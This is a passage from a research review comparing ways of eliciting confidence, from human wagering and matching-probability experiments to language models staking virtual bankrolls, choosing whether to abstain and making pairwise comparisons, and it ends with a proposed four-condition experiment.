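The researchers estimated how noisy each person's perception was from their accuracy at different levels of difficulty. As a benchmark, they then calculated the confidence an ideal observer would have with equally noisy evidence.

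| Method | Reports of 50% | Reports of 100% | Correlation between actual and predicted AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid rating | 7.5% | 25.0% | 0.29 |
| Quadratic-score stake | 25.5% | 39.8% | 0.06 |
| Matching probability | 3.8% | 22.6% | 0.36 |

Matching probabilities came closest to the predicted distribution of confidence. Under the quadratic score, nearly two thirds of choices were either the safe payment or the boldest bet. Risk aversion can explain the safe choices but not the boldest bets, which were more than twice as common as the predicted 18%. Massoni and colleagues suggest that people distort their confidence when they have to translate it into stakes.

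Weak incentives may also have contributed. Someone with a credence of 0.75 would lose about 0.6 cents on average by choosing either extreme, which earns 7.5 cents, instead of the best pair, which earns 8.1 cents. But people used the extremes much less under matching probabilities, where the same misreports cost about 0.5 cents. The difference between these two groups is therefore probably due more to how the researchers presented the choice than to how much they paid.

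The advantage of matching probabilities was mostly in the level of confidence. Average AUROC fell short of the prediction by about 0.07 with matching probabilities and 0.06 with each of the other methods, so paying for confidence showed no sign of improving discrimination. The correlation of 0.36 was also not significantly higher than the 0.29 for unpaid ratings. The slider for the unpaid ratings started at 75 and many people left it there, which was an avoidable flaw.

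### A betting instruction that seemed to help

The clearest result in favour of betting comes from *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (Nagamura, Onishi and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 237 people online and analysed data from 204. On each of 72 trials, participants heard a sequence of seven tones and, three seconds later, a second sequence, then said whether the two matched. Before hearing the second sequence, one group rated their confidence in remembering the first. The other group chose between a safe bet, which earned one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a risky bet, which earned two points for a right answer and lost one for a wrong one. Both groups also rated their confidence after answering.

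The researchers measured *metacognitive efficiency*, which corrects for the fact that confidence usually separates right from wrong answers better when the task is easier. The calculation starts with $d'$, which measures how well a person tells matching sequences from non-matching ones. From $d'$, signal detection theory predicts how informative confidence would be if it used all the evidence behind the answer. The researchers then work backwards from the confidence people actually expressed to find the $d'$ that would have predicted it, which they call meta-$d'$. The measure of efficiency is the ratio

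$$\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

For example, if a person has a $d'$ of 1.0 but their confidence is only as informative as an ideal observer's would be at a $d'$ of 0.6, their efficiency is 0.6. A confidence judgement made before the second sequence will usually have an efficiency below 1, because the person has heard only half of the evidence.

The betting group had higher efficiency, although both groups were equally accurate on the task. The betting group's later confidence ratings were also more efficient, even though everyone received the same instructions for those ratings. Nagamura and colleagues suggest that betting may spare people the step of putting a feeling into words, or that the prospect of a loss may make them judge more carefully.

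These findings warrant caution for several reasons. The size of the effect on advance confidence is very uncertain, with an estimate of 8.8 on the statistical model's scale and a 95% interval from 3.8 to 17.7. When the researchers scored the rating group's replies as if they had been bets, the two groups' total points did not differ. The groups also received different feedback. The rating group learned only whether each answer was right, while the betting group saw the points it had won or lost.

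Another problem with the bets is that someone maximising expected points would always take the risky one. Its expected payoff is higher whenever the chance of being right is above 0.5, and even a pure guess between "same" and "different" has a chance of 0.5. The researchers nevertheless told participants not to stick to one option. The points had no cash value, so the experiment mainly tests the effect of a change in instructions. That makes it relevant to prompts that ask a language model to "bet", but it provides little evidence about real stakes.

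### How money changes confidence reports

Paying people to report their confidence accurately can both help and hurt. In *Two sides of the same coin*, Lebreton, Langdon and colleagues (2018) had people judge which of two patterns had the higher contrast and then report their confidence under a matching-probability scheme. They varied the amount of money at stake and whether participants could gain or lose it. Larger amounts slightly improved discrimination. But the prospect of a gain raised confidence and the prospect of a loss lowered it, while accuracy did not change correspondingly. People were already overconfident, so the chance to win money made their calibration worse.

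In theory, this shouldn't happen with matching probabilities, because reporting one's actual credence is best whether a gain or a loss is at stake. The effect also occurs when people aren't paid for their confidence reports. *Contextual influence on confidence judgments in human reinforcement learning* found that people were less confident when learning to avoid losses than when learning to win money, with both free ratings and matching probabilities. *Robust valence-induced biases on motor response and confidence in human reinforcement learning* reported the same bias across six experiments with 108 people in total. The bias may be related to defending one's own choice, since *Monetary incentives bias confidence judgements less in the absence of choice* (Salem-Garcia, Massoni and Lebreton, 2024) found that it was weaker when people had not made the choice themselves.

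The improvement in discrimination is less well established. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a follow-up study, did not reproduce it. However, participants' points in that study depended on whether their choices were right, not on how accurate their confidence ratings were, so they had less reason to rate carefully.

In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) tested the effects of paying people for their predictions. In two experiments with 128 and 129 people, participants studied 60 words and estimated their chance of later recalling each one. One group was paid only for recall, while the other could also gain or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction. The extra payments slightly improved how well predictions distinguished recalled words from forgotten ones in the first experiment, but not in the second.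 In both experiments, they raised confidence and produced substantial overconfidence. The researchers advise against using such payments in memory research.

The payoff for predictions was linear, so it rewarded predictions of 0% or 100% instead of honest probabilities. That could explain why predictions would become more extreme in both directions. But the payments raised predictions for all kinds of words, so the payoff rule is probably not the whole explanation.

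Paying for predictions creates another problem when people control the outcome. A participant could memorise six words, predict 100% for those and 0% for the other 54, and earn the maximum for accuracy. To discourage this, Bröder and colleagues paid 5 cents for the first word recalled, 6 for the second, 7 for the third and so on. A prediction of 0% earned 5 cents if the participant forgot the word and lost 5 cents if they recalled it, a difference of 10 cents. The payment for recalling a word exceeded this difference only from the seventh word on, which paid 11 cents.

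They also describe an earlier experiment by Yates and co-workers that compared the probabilities people stated with those inferred from the lowest price at which they would sell a bet on their answer. When American students answered trivia questions, their prices implied more overconfidence than their stated probabilities did, but the method made no difference to Taiwanese students' calibration.

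### Tokens that run out within a question

In all of these comparisons, betting more on one answer did not reduce the amount available to bet on the next. Some other tasks give people a limited supply to bet with. Ruffman and colleagues, whose experiment Dienes and Seth describe, gave three-year-olds ten tokens to divide among the possible answers to a question. The children's bets could reflect objective probabilities, but they were unrelated to whether the children were right about what another person falsely believed.

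Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2024), in *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy*, used the same idea with adults and real money. Students at Georgia State University took a 36-question intelligence test in which they had to find the missing piece of a pattern among eight options. For each question, they divided 80 tokens among the options. If $r_i$ is the share of tokens on option $i$ and $c$ is the right option, the payment in dollars was

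$$1+2r_c-\sum_i r_i^2$$

Placing all 80 tokens on one option earned $2 if it was right and nothing if it was wrong. Splitting them equally between two options earned $1.50 if one was right and $0.50 if neither was. Putting ten tokens on each option guaranteed $1.13.

Participants received another 80 tokens for each new question, so the tokens were scarce only within a question, and participants did not have to compare their confidence across questions. Exactly one of the eight options was right, so each split of the tokens represented a set of probabilities adding up to 1, which was scored with a version of the Brier score for several answers. Using tokens made it easier to see that the probabilities had to add up to 1, and a display updated the possible payments as participants moved the tokens.

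Harrison and colleagues compared this task with one in which participants had to put a single token on one option for each question. The 80-token group had 92 people and the one-token group had 95. The share of tokens on the right answer didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the 80-token group's earnings, as a share of the maximum payment, were 7.5 percentage points higher. The gain was greater for women than for men, and for Black participants than for others. The gain appeared mainly in the last dozen questions, which were the hardest.

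Part of this advantage comes from the payment rule. Someone with no idea of the answer could guarantee $1.13 by spreading 80 tokens evenly, but would earn only $0.25 on average by placing a single token. To benefit, participants still had to recognise when they didn't know the answer. Many did, and went from putting all 80 tokens on one option in the early questions to putting 10 on each in the late ones. The experiment didn't compare tokens with stated percentages, so it can't show whether dividing tokens reveals more than asking for them.

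### Trading points for safety

Other tasks make people give up possible winnings for a better chance of success. In the second experiment of Lee, Yabuki and colleagues (2023), *Metacognitive bias resulting from trade-off between local and global motion signals*, 29 people judged the direction of a moving pattern and then set a bar around their answer. A wider bar was more likely to include the true direction but put fewer points at stake. If the bar missed, the participant lost those points. The scarce resource was precision, and participants made the trade-off afresh on each of the 500 trials.

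People set wider bars when their errors were larger, but only weakly (the average correlations were roughly 0.14 to 0.25). They also set wider bars for patterns of noisy elements than for patterns of clearer ones, even when their errors were the same size. So the trade-off didn't stop people from confusing a clear image with a correct judgement.

In *Feeling lucky?*, participants made a movement towards a target and then drew a circle around the target to show how far off they might be. Smaller circles could earn more points, but only if the movement had ended inside them. When people missed by more than 40 millimetres, their circles were nearly always too small. The researchers interpret this as gambling on a high score, but the size of a circle can't show whether people were gambling or didn't realise how badly they had missed.

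A guaranteed reward creates a similar trade-off. Garcia-Cordero, Sedeño and colleagues (2019), in *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, had 75 people pick the largest of nine circles. On 47 trials, participants then rated their confidence on a slider. On another 47, they either took a guaranteed point or bet to win or lose three. Betting meant giving up the guaranteed point, and again the choice affected only that trial.

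Patients with frontotemporal dementia or a stroke in the frontal and insular regions of the brain gave normal confidence ratings but bet more often than healthy participants. Patients with Alzheimer's disease rated their confidence higher and bet more often. The researchers concluded that the first two groups had trouble using what they knew about their own performance to place suitable bets. However, betting has a higher expected payoff than playing safe whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, and the researchers kept accuracy near 75%. At that accuracy, always betting earns an average of 1.5 points per trial, compared with 1 for always playing safe. Frequent betting therefore isn't necessarily a mistake, and a greater taste for risk could also explain it.

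### Limits shared across questions

*Temporal attention causes systematic biases in visual confidence* (Recht, Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2019) used the payment rule closest to a budget shared across many questions. The study analysed data from 32 people, who each completed 500 trials of identifying two letters in a rapid stream. Participants gave each answer one, two or three points to show their confidence. After every 25 trials, the computer drew one of the points given to first-letter answers and paid €0.50 if that answer was correct. It made a separate draw for the second letter under the same rule.

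Under this rule, extra points on one answer make the computer less likely to draw a point from any other. The total number of points isn't fixed, but only the relative amounts matter, as with a budget that must be spent in full. Giving three points to every answer has the same effect as giving one to each.

The running example shows how this works. With equal points on claims A to D, the chance of drawing a point from a true claim is the average of the four credences, 0.725. With three points on A and one on each of the others, it rises to

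$$\frac{3\times0.95+0.80+0.65+0.50}{6}=0.80$$

Adding a point to a claim helps only if the agent's credence in it is above the current chance of winning. The best number of points for a claim therefore depends on the other claims in the batch. The rule also encourages extreme allocations, because if adding a second point to a claim helps, adding a third does too.

Recht and colleagues used this rule to motivate careful ratings and didn't compare it with another method. Participants gave more points to right answers than to wrong ones, but the incentive didn't remove every bias. People were much less confident about the second letter when it came immediately after the first than when it came much later, even though they identified it about equally well in both cases.

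Dienes and Seth's bettors also started with a single stock of ten sweets, but it didn't limit their bets. They learned their winnings only at the end, could keep betting below a zero balance, and never had to pay a debt. Experiments in which people divide one fixed stock of stakes among many separate questions appear to be very rare or nonexistent. Nobody seems to have compared such a budget with ratings or proper scores on the same questions, so the human evidence doesn't show whether having to divide a limited stock among claims improves discrimination.

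### Why the comparisons disagree

Attitudes to risk explain some of the conflicting results, such as the bettors' reluctance to risk a second sweet and the safe choices under the quadratic score. Both problems were smaller when people could not lose anything or used matching probabilities. But attitudes to risk don't explain why so many of Massoni and colleagues' participants chose the boldest bet, or why paying for predictions made people more confident.

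*Sources of confidence judgments in implicit cognition* (Tunney, 2005) found that a choice between high and low confidence detected weak knowledge of letter strings that a scale from 50% to 100% missed. A two-option wager may therefore look better or worse depending on the rating scale it is compared with. Dienes and Seth made the comparison fairer by giving both groups two options, and found no advantage for the wager.

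Instructions can affect results as much as payoffs do. Dienes and Seth told participants in their rating group that "guessing" meant they might as well have flipped a coin. This removed much of the ambiguity that supporters of wagering see as the main weakness of verbal reports. Massoni and colleagues, by contrast, explained the quadratic score but left participants to choose among unfamiliar pairs of payments. A clearly explained rating scale can easily outperform a confusing bet, even when the bet has better incentives in theory.

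Feedback also changes confidence reports. Bao, Edelson and Hare (2026), in *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion*, used a dot-counting task much like the one in Paris, with a payment scheme designed so that attitudes to risk should not distort the reports. Without feedback, people were less confident than an unbiased observer would have been. A separate group of 108 people learned after each trial whether they were right, and they were more confident but not significantly more accurate. Massoni and colleagues gave feedback throughout their dot task and found overconfidence with all three methods. Whether people appear overconfident or underconfident can therefore depend on feedback as well as on how the experimenter asks.

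## Experiments that give a language model a bankroll

In the pilot study *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) gave language models a single stock of points to divide among many separate questions, which the human experiments had not done. Six models first answered 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether 9,835,109 is prime. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R2 and DeepSeek R1 got between 90% and 97% right. Claude 3 Haiku got 38%, and Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, got 22%.

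Three other models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) then forecast whether each answer was right. They saw the question and a short description of the answering model, but not its name or its answer. Each forecaster did the whole task six times. In three runs, it only said yes or no. In the other three, it also staked between 1 and 100,000 "LLMCoin" on each forecast at even odds. Its starting bankroll was 1,000,000 coins, which existed only in the prompt.

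Each run had four rounds of 25 questions, so the bankroll had to cover about 150 bets in each round. Between rounds, forecasters learned which answers had been right, and those in the betting runs also learned their new balance. Each condition had nine runs of 600 forecasts, for a total of 5,400.

### Better forecasts, or a simpler rule?

Forecasts were right 81.5% of the time with bets and 79.1% without. With only nine runs per condition, chance could explain that difference (p = .089). Accuracy also improved more with bets, rising from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last, compared with a rise from 79.4% to 82.3% without bets (p = .011 for the difference in improvement). But almost half of the extra improvement comes from the betting runs' lower accuracy in the first round, before any feedback. The prompts also differed in the role they gave the model, which was a "careful forecaster"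 without bets and an "expert gambler" with them.

Simply predicting that the four strong models are always right and the two weak ones always wrong would have beaten both conditions, with an accuracy of 86.2% without reading the questions. Forecasters moved closer to this rule when they bet, predicting that the two weak models would be right 31% of the time, compared with 48% without bets. Two Mistral runs and one Qwen run had identical accuracies of 80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3% in rounds 2 to 4, as would be expected if all three had adopted the rule after the first round. The bankroll may have made forecasters respond more strongly to feedback, but that is a different benefit from revealing how confident they were.

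### What the stakes reveal

Larger stakes went with more accurate forecasts:

| Stake in coins | Bets | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Todasco concludes that stakes are a useful signal of confidence that plain yes-or-no forecasts lack. The stakes rank the forecasts in roughly the right order, but they can't be read as probabilities. The smallest bets won 74% of the time, although a bet of 1,000 coins from a bankroll of a million looks like a guess. Even a confident forecaster can stake an average of only 6,667 coins per bet when a million coins must cover 150 bets.

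The order is also less informative than the successes in the top row suggest, because only 3% of bets were for 40,000 coins or more. Treating the four bands as four levels of confidence gives an AUROC of about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. In one run, Qwen staked a single coin on every forecast in the first round, so 150 of the 871 smallest bets carried no information about individual forecasts.

Part of the pattern comes from the growth of the bankroll. The average balance rose from 1.0 million coins at the start of round 1 to 4.3 million at the start of round 4, and accuracy rose over the same period. If every forecaster had spread its whole balance evenly over the 150 bets in each round, the average stake would have been about 6,700 coins in round 1, 10,000 in round 2, 17,000 in round 3 and 29,000 in round 4. Bets of up to 10,000 coins would then have come from the first two rounds and been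 right 77% of the time, while larger bets would have come from the last two and been right 86% of the time. The actual figures were 75% and 90%, so betting the same amount on every forecast in a round could have produced more than half of the 15-point gap.

Large stakes may also reflect which model gave the answer. A forecaster that followed the simple rule and staked more on the four strong models than on the two weak ones would get an AUROC of 0.73 for its own forecasts, again without reading the questions. There is some evidence that the forecasters used more than the model's identity. If the 170 largest bets had been placed at random on the strong models' answers, about ten would have lost, but only two did. This evidence is weaker than it looks because all nine runs bet on the same 600 answers.

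The final balances also test whether the forecasters chose their stakes well. If they had staked their whole bankroll evenly, with the same accuracy in each round, they would have turned a million coins into 7.0 million on average. They actually ended with an average of 6.7 million. All three Qwen runs beat even staking, and all three Grok runs fell short of it. Coins left unstaked could explain some of the shortfall, so it doesn't prove that the Grok stakes were uninformative. But the comparison does show that the large profits, which averaged 569%, are not evidence that the forecasters chose their stakes well.

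The study's most important limitation is that it had no condition in which models stated probabilities. Stated probabilities might have ranked the forecasts just as well as the bets did, so the study can't show that betting reveals more than asking. Models can rank their forecasts informatively without stakes. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), models predicted football results and reported their overall confidence. Accuracy rose from 49.8% in the group of forecasts with the lowest relative confidence to 73.1% in the group with the highest.

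### Limits that a model has to track itself

In three of Todasco's nine betting runs, the forecaster staked about 0.2% more than it had. The excess was too small to affect the results much, and Todasco kept the runs. A more serious problem was that Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the three forecasters originally planned, never completed a betting run. It repeatedly stalled while reasoning and gave no valid output, so Qwen took its place.

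The cause of Kimi's failure is unclear, but choosing 150 stakes while keeping their total under a limit is a substantial arithmetic task. A model that does it badly may produce a worse confidence signal even if it can judge well which forecasts are likely to be right. Replacing models that can't finish also means the results describe only models that can. *BAGEN* (2026) found a related weakness in five leading models. When estimating how many tokens they would use on a task, all five underestimated more often than they overestimated.

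A program can do the bookkeeping instead, but this doesn't ensure sensible stakes. In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models bet through a full season of English Premier League football, using one tool to place bets and another to check the balance. Five models played the season five times each. All five lost money on average, from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 90% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 runs lost the entire bankroll.

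In seven runs, the model wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never used it to place bets. One Kimi run ended with an accidental bet of 98% of its remaining bankroll on a single match. Because many of the stakes came from improvised rules or mistakes, they are weak evidence of the models' credences. The final balances also combine the effects of forecasting and staking. The models lost money mainly because their probabilities were less accurate than the bookmakers', and poor staking increased the losses.

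Newer models still differ greatly in how they handle a bankroll. Bencsik, Velkey and Udvarnoki (2026), in *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data*, gave AI agents $10 of virtual money to stake on financial forecasting models the agents had built. When 16 agents running Claude Opus 5.5 could decide how much to stake, 11 staked their entire balance in every round. This policy was reasonable, because nearly all stakes made money unless the agent had deliberately reversed its forecasts, but it shows only that an agent expects a profit.

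Half of the 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol never staked anything. In one of the experiments, the agents that never staked had stopped working while still building their forecasting models, so their zero stakes reflected a failure to take part rather than low confidence.

### Getting an ordering from pairs

If stakes mainly provide an ordering, pairwise comparisons are a simpler way to get one. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, showed a model two questions with its own answers and asked which answer it was more confident about. They paired each question with up to 15 others chosen at random. The model needed no bankroll, feedback or arithmetic.

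The comparisons are sometimes inconsistent. A model may prefer its answer to question 1 over question 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1. The researchers therefore treated each question as a player in a tournament and used standard methods for rating players. In the Bradley–Terry method, each question $i$ has a positive score $s_i$, and the probability that it wins a comparison with question $j$ is

$$\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}$$

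A question with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 three times out of four. The method finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons at once. Elo, the rating system used in chess, instead updates the scores after each comparison and changes them more when the result is surprising. TrueSkill also tracks how uncertain each score is. The three methods gave similar results.

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main measure was the average accuracy of a model that answers only its most confident questions, taken over every possible cut-off. Here are the gains in percentage points from the best pairwise method for each model:

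| Model | Gain over one direct rating | Gain over repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | −0.1 |

The second column is the fairer comparison because a direct rating takes one model call per question, while the other methods used up to 15. Repeated sampling here combined the confidence ratings from each attempt as well as the answers. It tended to do better than pairwise comparison on commonsense questions but worse on most science and mathematics questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained little, probably because its direct ratings were already good. All five models are now old, and current models may also have less to gain.

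GPT-4o's average score fell from 87.2% to 81.9% when it had to say which question was harder without seeing its own answers. The score also fell slightly, from 87.2% to 86.8%, when it was asked to reason before choosing.

Pairwise comparison, like a budget that must be spent in full, shows a model's relative confidence across questions but not its overall level of confidence. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the question with the strongest preference gets 1 and the one with the weakest gets 0, whether the model is likely to get nearly all of them right or nearly all of them wrong. At 15 comparisons per question, ordering 150 answers takes 2,250 calls, whereas a model can write 150 stakes in one reply. Other good orderings also take more compute. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), agreement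 among repeated samples separated levels of accuracy about twice as well as stated confidence did, but used about ten times as much compute.

Singh and Rezaeimanesh (2026) explain in *Ordinal Gates, Cardinal Bets* that ranking a model's answers by confidence is enough for some uses, such as checking the least certain tenth. Accepting every answer with a confidence above 0.7, or investing more when confidence is higher, also requires the confidence values themselves to be meaningful. In their simulated trading, a mismatch between the confidence scores and the rule for converting them into investments led one system to take up to 2.8 times its intended risk.

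### Stakes and probabilities from the same model

A few studies have collected both probabilities and bets. Among those with newer models, the closest follow-up to Todasco's pilot is *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026). Before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four models gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, then staked up to $100 of virtual money at real market odds.

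The models chose the same most likely result in 92% of matches but staked very differently. The correlation between stake and stated confidence was 0.85 for Grok, 0.54 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.53 for GPT-5.5 and −0.20 for Claude Opus 4.8. At market odds, the best stake depends on the gap between the bettor's probability and the market's, so a high correlation with confidence isn't necessarily good. Grok's stakes had a correlation of only 0.13 with that gap. Claude staked more on outsiders that it thought the market had underrated, a sensible strategy in principle, but it lost 18% of the money it staked.

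The models made these bets with a fresh $100 for each match, not a budget shared across matches. Each model also gave its probabilities and its bet in the same reply, so we can't tell from the study what either would have been if requested alone.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) used a bankroll of $100 per agent that carried over across 50 questions. But a formula calculated each stake from the agent's stated confidence, the market price and the agent's wealth, so the stakes couldn't add any information about the agent's confidence beyond what it had stated.

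In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which earned the model $1 if it succeeded and cost it $1 if it failed. The model stated its chance of success on each contract, then accepted or declined. Its choices were largely consistent with its stated probabilities, which were too high.

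This study also shows that a model can earn more after feedback without getting better at telling which tasks it can do. As Claude Sonnet 3.5 saw its earlier failures, it became more cautious, accepting far fewer contracts, and made more money. Its AUROC did not improve, and its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have compared stated probabilities, scored probabilities, unlimited stakes and limited stakes using the same questions and the same models. Such an experiment could use these four conditions, with the model's claims in batches of ten:

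| Condition | Reply for each claim | Payoff described in the prompt | Limit on the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | Probability of being right | None | None |
| Scored probability | Probability of being right | Brier score | None |
| Unlimited stakes | 0 to 100 points on "right" or "wrong" | Even odds, minus a quadratic fee | None |
| Limited stakes | 0 to 100 points on "right" or "wrong" | Even odds, minus a quadratic fee | Total stakes capped |

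With a fee of $s^2/200$ points for a stake of $s$ points, the second and third conditions have the same incentives, so a difference in results between them would come from the language of betting or the arithmetic it requires. A difference between unlimited and limited stakes would come from scarcity. The cap has to be low enough to constrain the model but high enough to allow several stakes. A reasonable starting point would be half of the model's average total stake per batch in the unlimited condition, measured on separate questions.

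Some models bet on everything when one bet doesn't reduce what they can stake on others. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 bet that all its answers were right, including those it had just withdrawn. Experimenters therefore need the unlimited condition to tell whether a limit changes this behaviour.

Each model should answer all the questions first, and every condition should then use those same answers. Otherwise a betting prompt might change the model's answers as well as its confidence in them. Each condition needs a new conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier numbers. All four conditions should also show the ten claims together. If only the limited condition did, a better ordering might come from seeing the claims side by side rather than from the limit.

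A program should add up the stakes, send back any reply whose total exceeds the cap, and record how often this happens. The budget should reset with each batch, and the model should get no feedback until the end. This avoids the link between stake size and round that complicates Todasco's results, and it prevents one unlucky bet from affecting all the later ones. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), a single large loss could wipe out a Kelly bettor's bankroll, and some groups of models with better calibration and accuracy lost more money than others. The final balance is therefore a poor measure of confidence.

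The main measure should be AUROC within each batch, which all four conditions can provide. The Brier score is also available for the first three, because unlimited stakes convert directly to probabilities. Limited stakes don't reveal the level of confidence directly, so the experimenter would first have to use separate questions to measure how often stakes of each size win.

A model's stakes can agree with its stated probabilities without either being accurate. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would later stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Stakes could also reflect commitment more than correctness.

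The analysis should also include a baseline that ignores the model's confidence and uses only how often other models get each question right. This would serve the same purpose as the simple rule in the reanalysis of Todasco's data. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models' choices to answer or pass were partly related to how hard the question was for models in general, which a model might judge from the question alone.

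About 2,000 questions per model would be enough to detect a difference in AUROC of roughly 0.03. This assumes a 30% error rate, an AUROC of around 0.75, and a correlation of 0.5 between results in different conditions. Repeating the same questions would reduce the noise in the model's replies but would not replace a larger set of questions.

A useful fifth condition would ask the model simply to rank the ten claims. If ranking separated right answers from wrong ones as well as limited stakes did, points would be unnecessary when only the order matters.

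## Experiments that check a model's bets against its stated confidence

Under the working definition, a model has credences only if its choices fit the probabilities it states. Several studies have tested this by asking a model to state its confidence and to make a decision, such as whether to bet, abstain, use a search tool or pass the question to a teammate. None limited the total a model could stake across questions, so they test whether bets express confidence but not how a limited budget affects those bets.

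Some models bet against their stated probabilities more than half the time, while for others a single stated number predicts nearly every betting decision. The age of the models explains part of this variation, and the wording of the prompts probably explains more.

### Bets on the wrong side of the price

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small. The researchers first checked whether the models could handle a simple bet by giving each one $100 to bet on a fair coin in a market that priced heads at either 0.25 or 0.75.

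At a price of 0.25, a model that maximises expected money should stake all $100 on heads. A model with logarithmic utility should bet the Kelly share, $(0.5-0.25)/(1-0.25)$, which is about $33. At a price of 0.75, each model should stake the same amount on tails.

GPT-4o and both Gemini models chose the exact optimum every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small got the linear version right, but their stakes in the logarithmic version were off by $8 to $21. The prompt may have contributed to such errors, because one of its two worked examples is wrong. For a bettor who gives heads a probability of 0.15 when its price is 0.25, it gives a stake of $13.30 on tails, but the Kelly stake is $40. Gemma did worst, betting on the wrong side in two of the four versions, both times on the market favourite.

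The main experiment used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that opened after the models' training data ended. The researchers measured each model's confidence both as a stated probability and as the token probability of answering "T" instead of "F". A separate prompt then gave the model the market's probability, told it to form its own estimate, and asked it to bet some of its $100.

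A bet counted as consistent if it was on the side that would be profitable on average if the model's earlier stated confidence were correct. For example, a model that puts an event at 0.60 when the price is 0.80 should bet against it, even though it thinks the event is more likely than not. No model made consistent bets more than 79% of the time in any version of the test, and several, including the GPT models, did so less than half the time. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the optimum than betting nothing.

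A match of 79% is less alarming than it sounds, because a small change in an estimate can move it across a nearby price. Suppose a model's first estimates differ from the price with a standard deviation of 0.15, and its estimates when betting differ from its first ones with a standard deviation of 0.10. The second figure corresponds to an average shift of 0.08, the largest that Meyer and colleagues found when they reworded a question. If both differences follow bell curves, the model would bet against its first estimate 19% of the time.

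Random changes of this kind can't push the match below 50%, so something more systematic must have affected the GPT models. Deference to the market price doesn't explain the result well, because a model that averages its own probability with the price stays on the same side of the price, so it should bet less without switching sides. A general lean towards one side could explain it. The published prompt for logarithmic utility has one worked example, which recommends a bet on "Yes". If a model often followed that example while its earlier confidence was usually below the price, most of its bets would count as inconsistent. Comparing the share of "Yes" bets with the share implied by the stated probabilities would test this.

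The models' choices were fairly stable, with the same side chosen under linear and logarithmic utility about 90% of the time. Pal and colleagues think it plausible that the confidence measures were poor, and also that the models had no fixed internal confidence to measure.

They also ran two tests without bets. In one, models answering trivia questions could use a search tool that the prompt described as reliably correct. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and the researchers recorded whether it changed its answer. Models generally searched less and kept their answers more often when their confidence was higher, but the relationship was often weak. Mistral's stated confidence and Llama's token probabilities had almost no link with use of the search tool.

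The scores in these two tests are rank correlations across ten confidence groups, so they show whether behaviour moved in the right direction but give little indication of how far. A model that searched on 2% of its least confident answers and 1% of its most confident ones could get a perfect score. A model's calibration barely predicted its consistency, with an average rank correlation of 0.17. But with only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

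### Penalties that hardly change behaviour

A simpler test has no market or stake and measures only whether the model chooses to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from 2025 with RiskEval. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost $\lambda$ points, and abstaining earned nothing. A model should therefore answer only when its credence is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, the same threshold at which a loss-averse person accepts an even-odds bet. The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 91% for 10 and 99% for 100.

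The researchers varied the penalty up to 100 points and used three sets of questions: the very hard academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions, and school mathematics. Stated confidence barely changed with the penalty, which is right because a larger penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be true. But the models also barely changed how often they abstained, and kept answering nearly every question.

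The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 points or more. The researchers divided each score by $1+\lambda$ to make the scores comparable across penalties. On this scale, a model that answers every question scores its accuracy minus the threshold. The last column shows what each model would have scored if a program had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

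| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit its confidence | Actual score | Score with the threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, thinking | 0.76 | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3 Next, thinking | 0.94 | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

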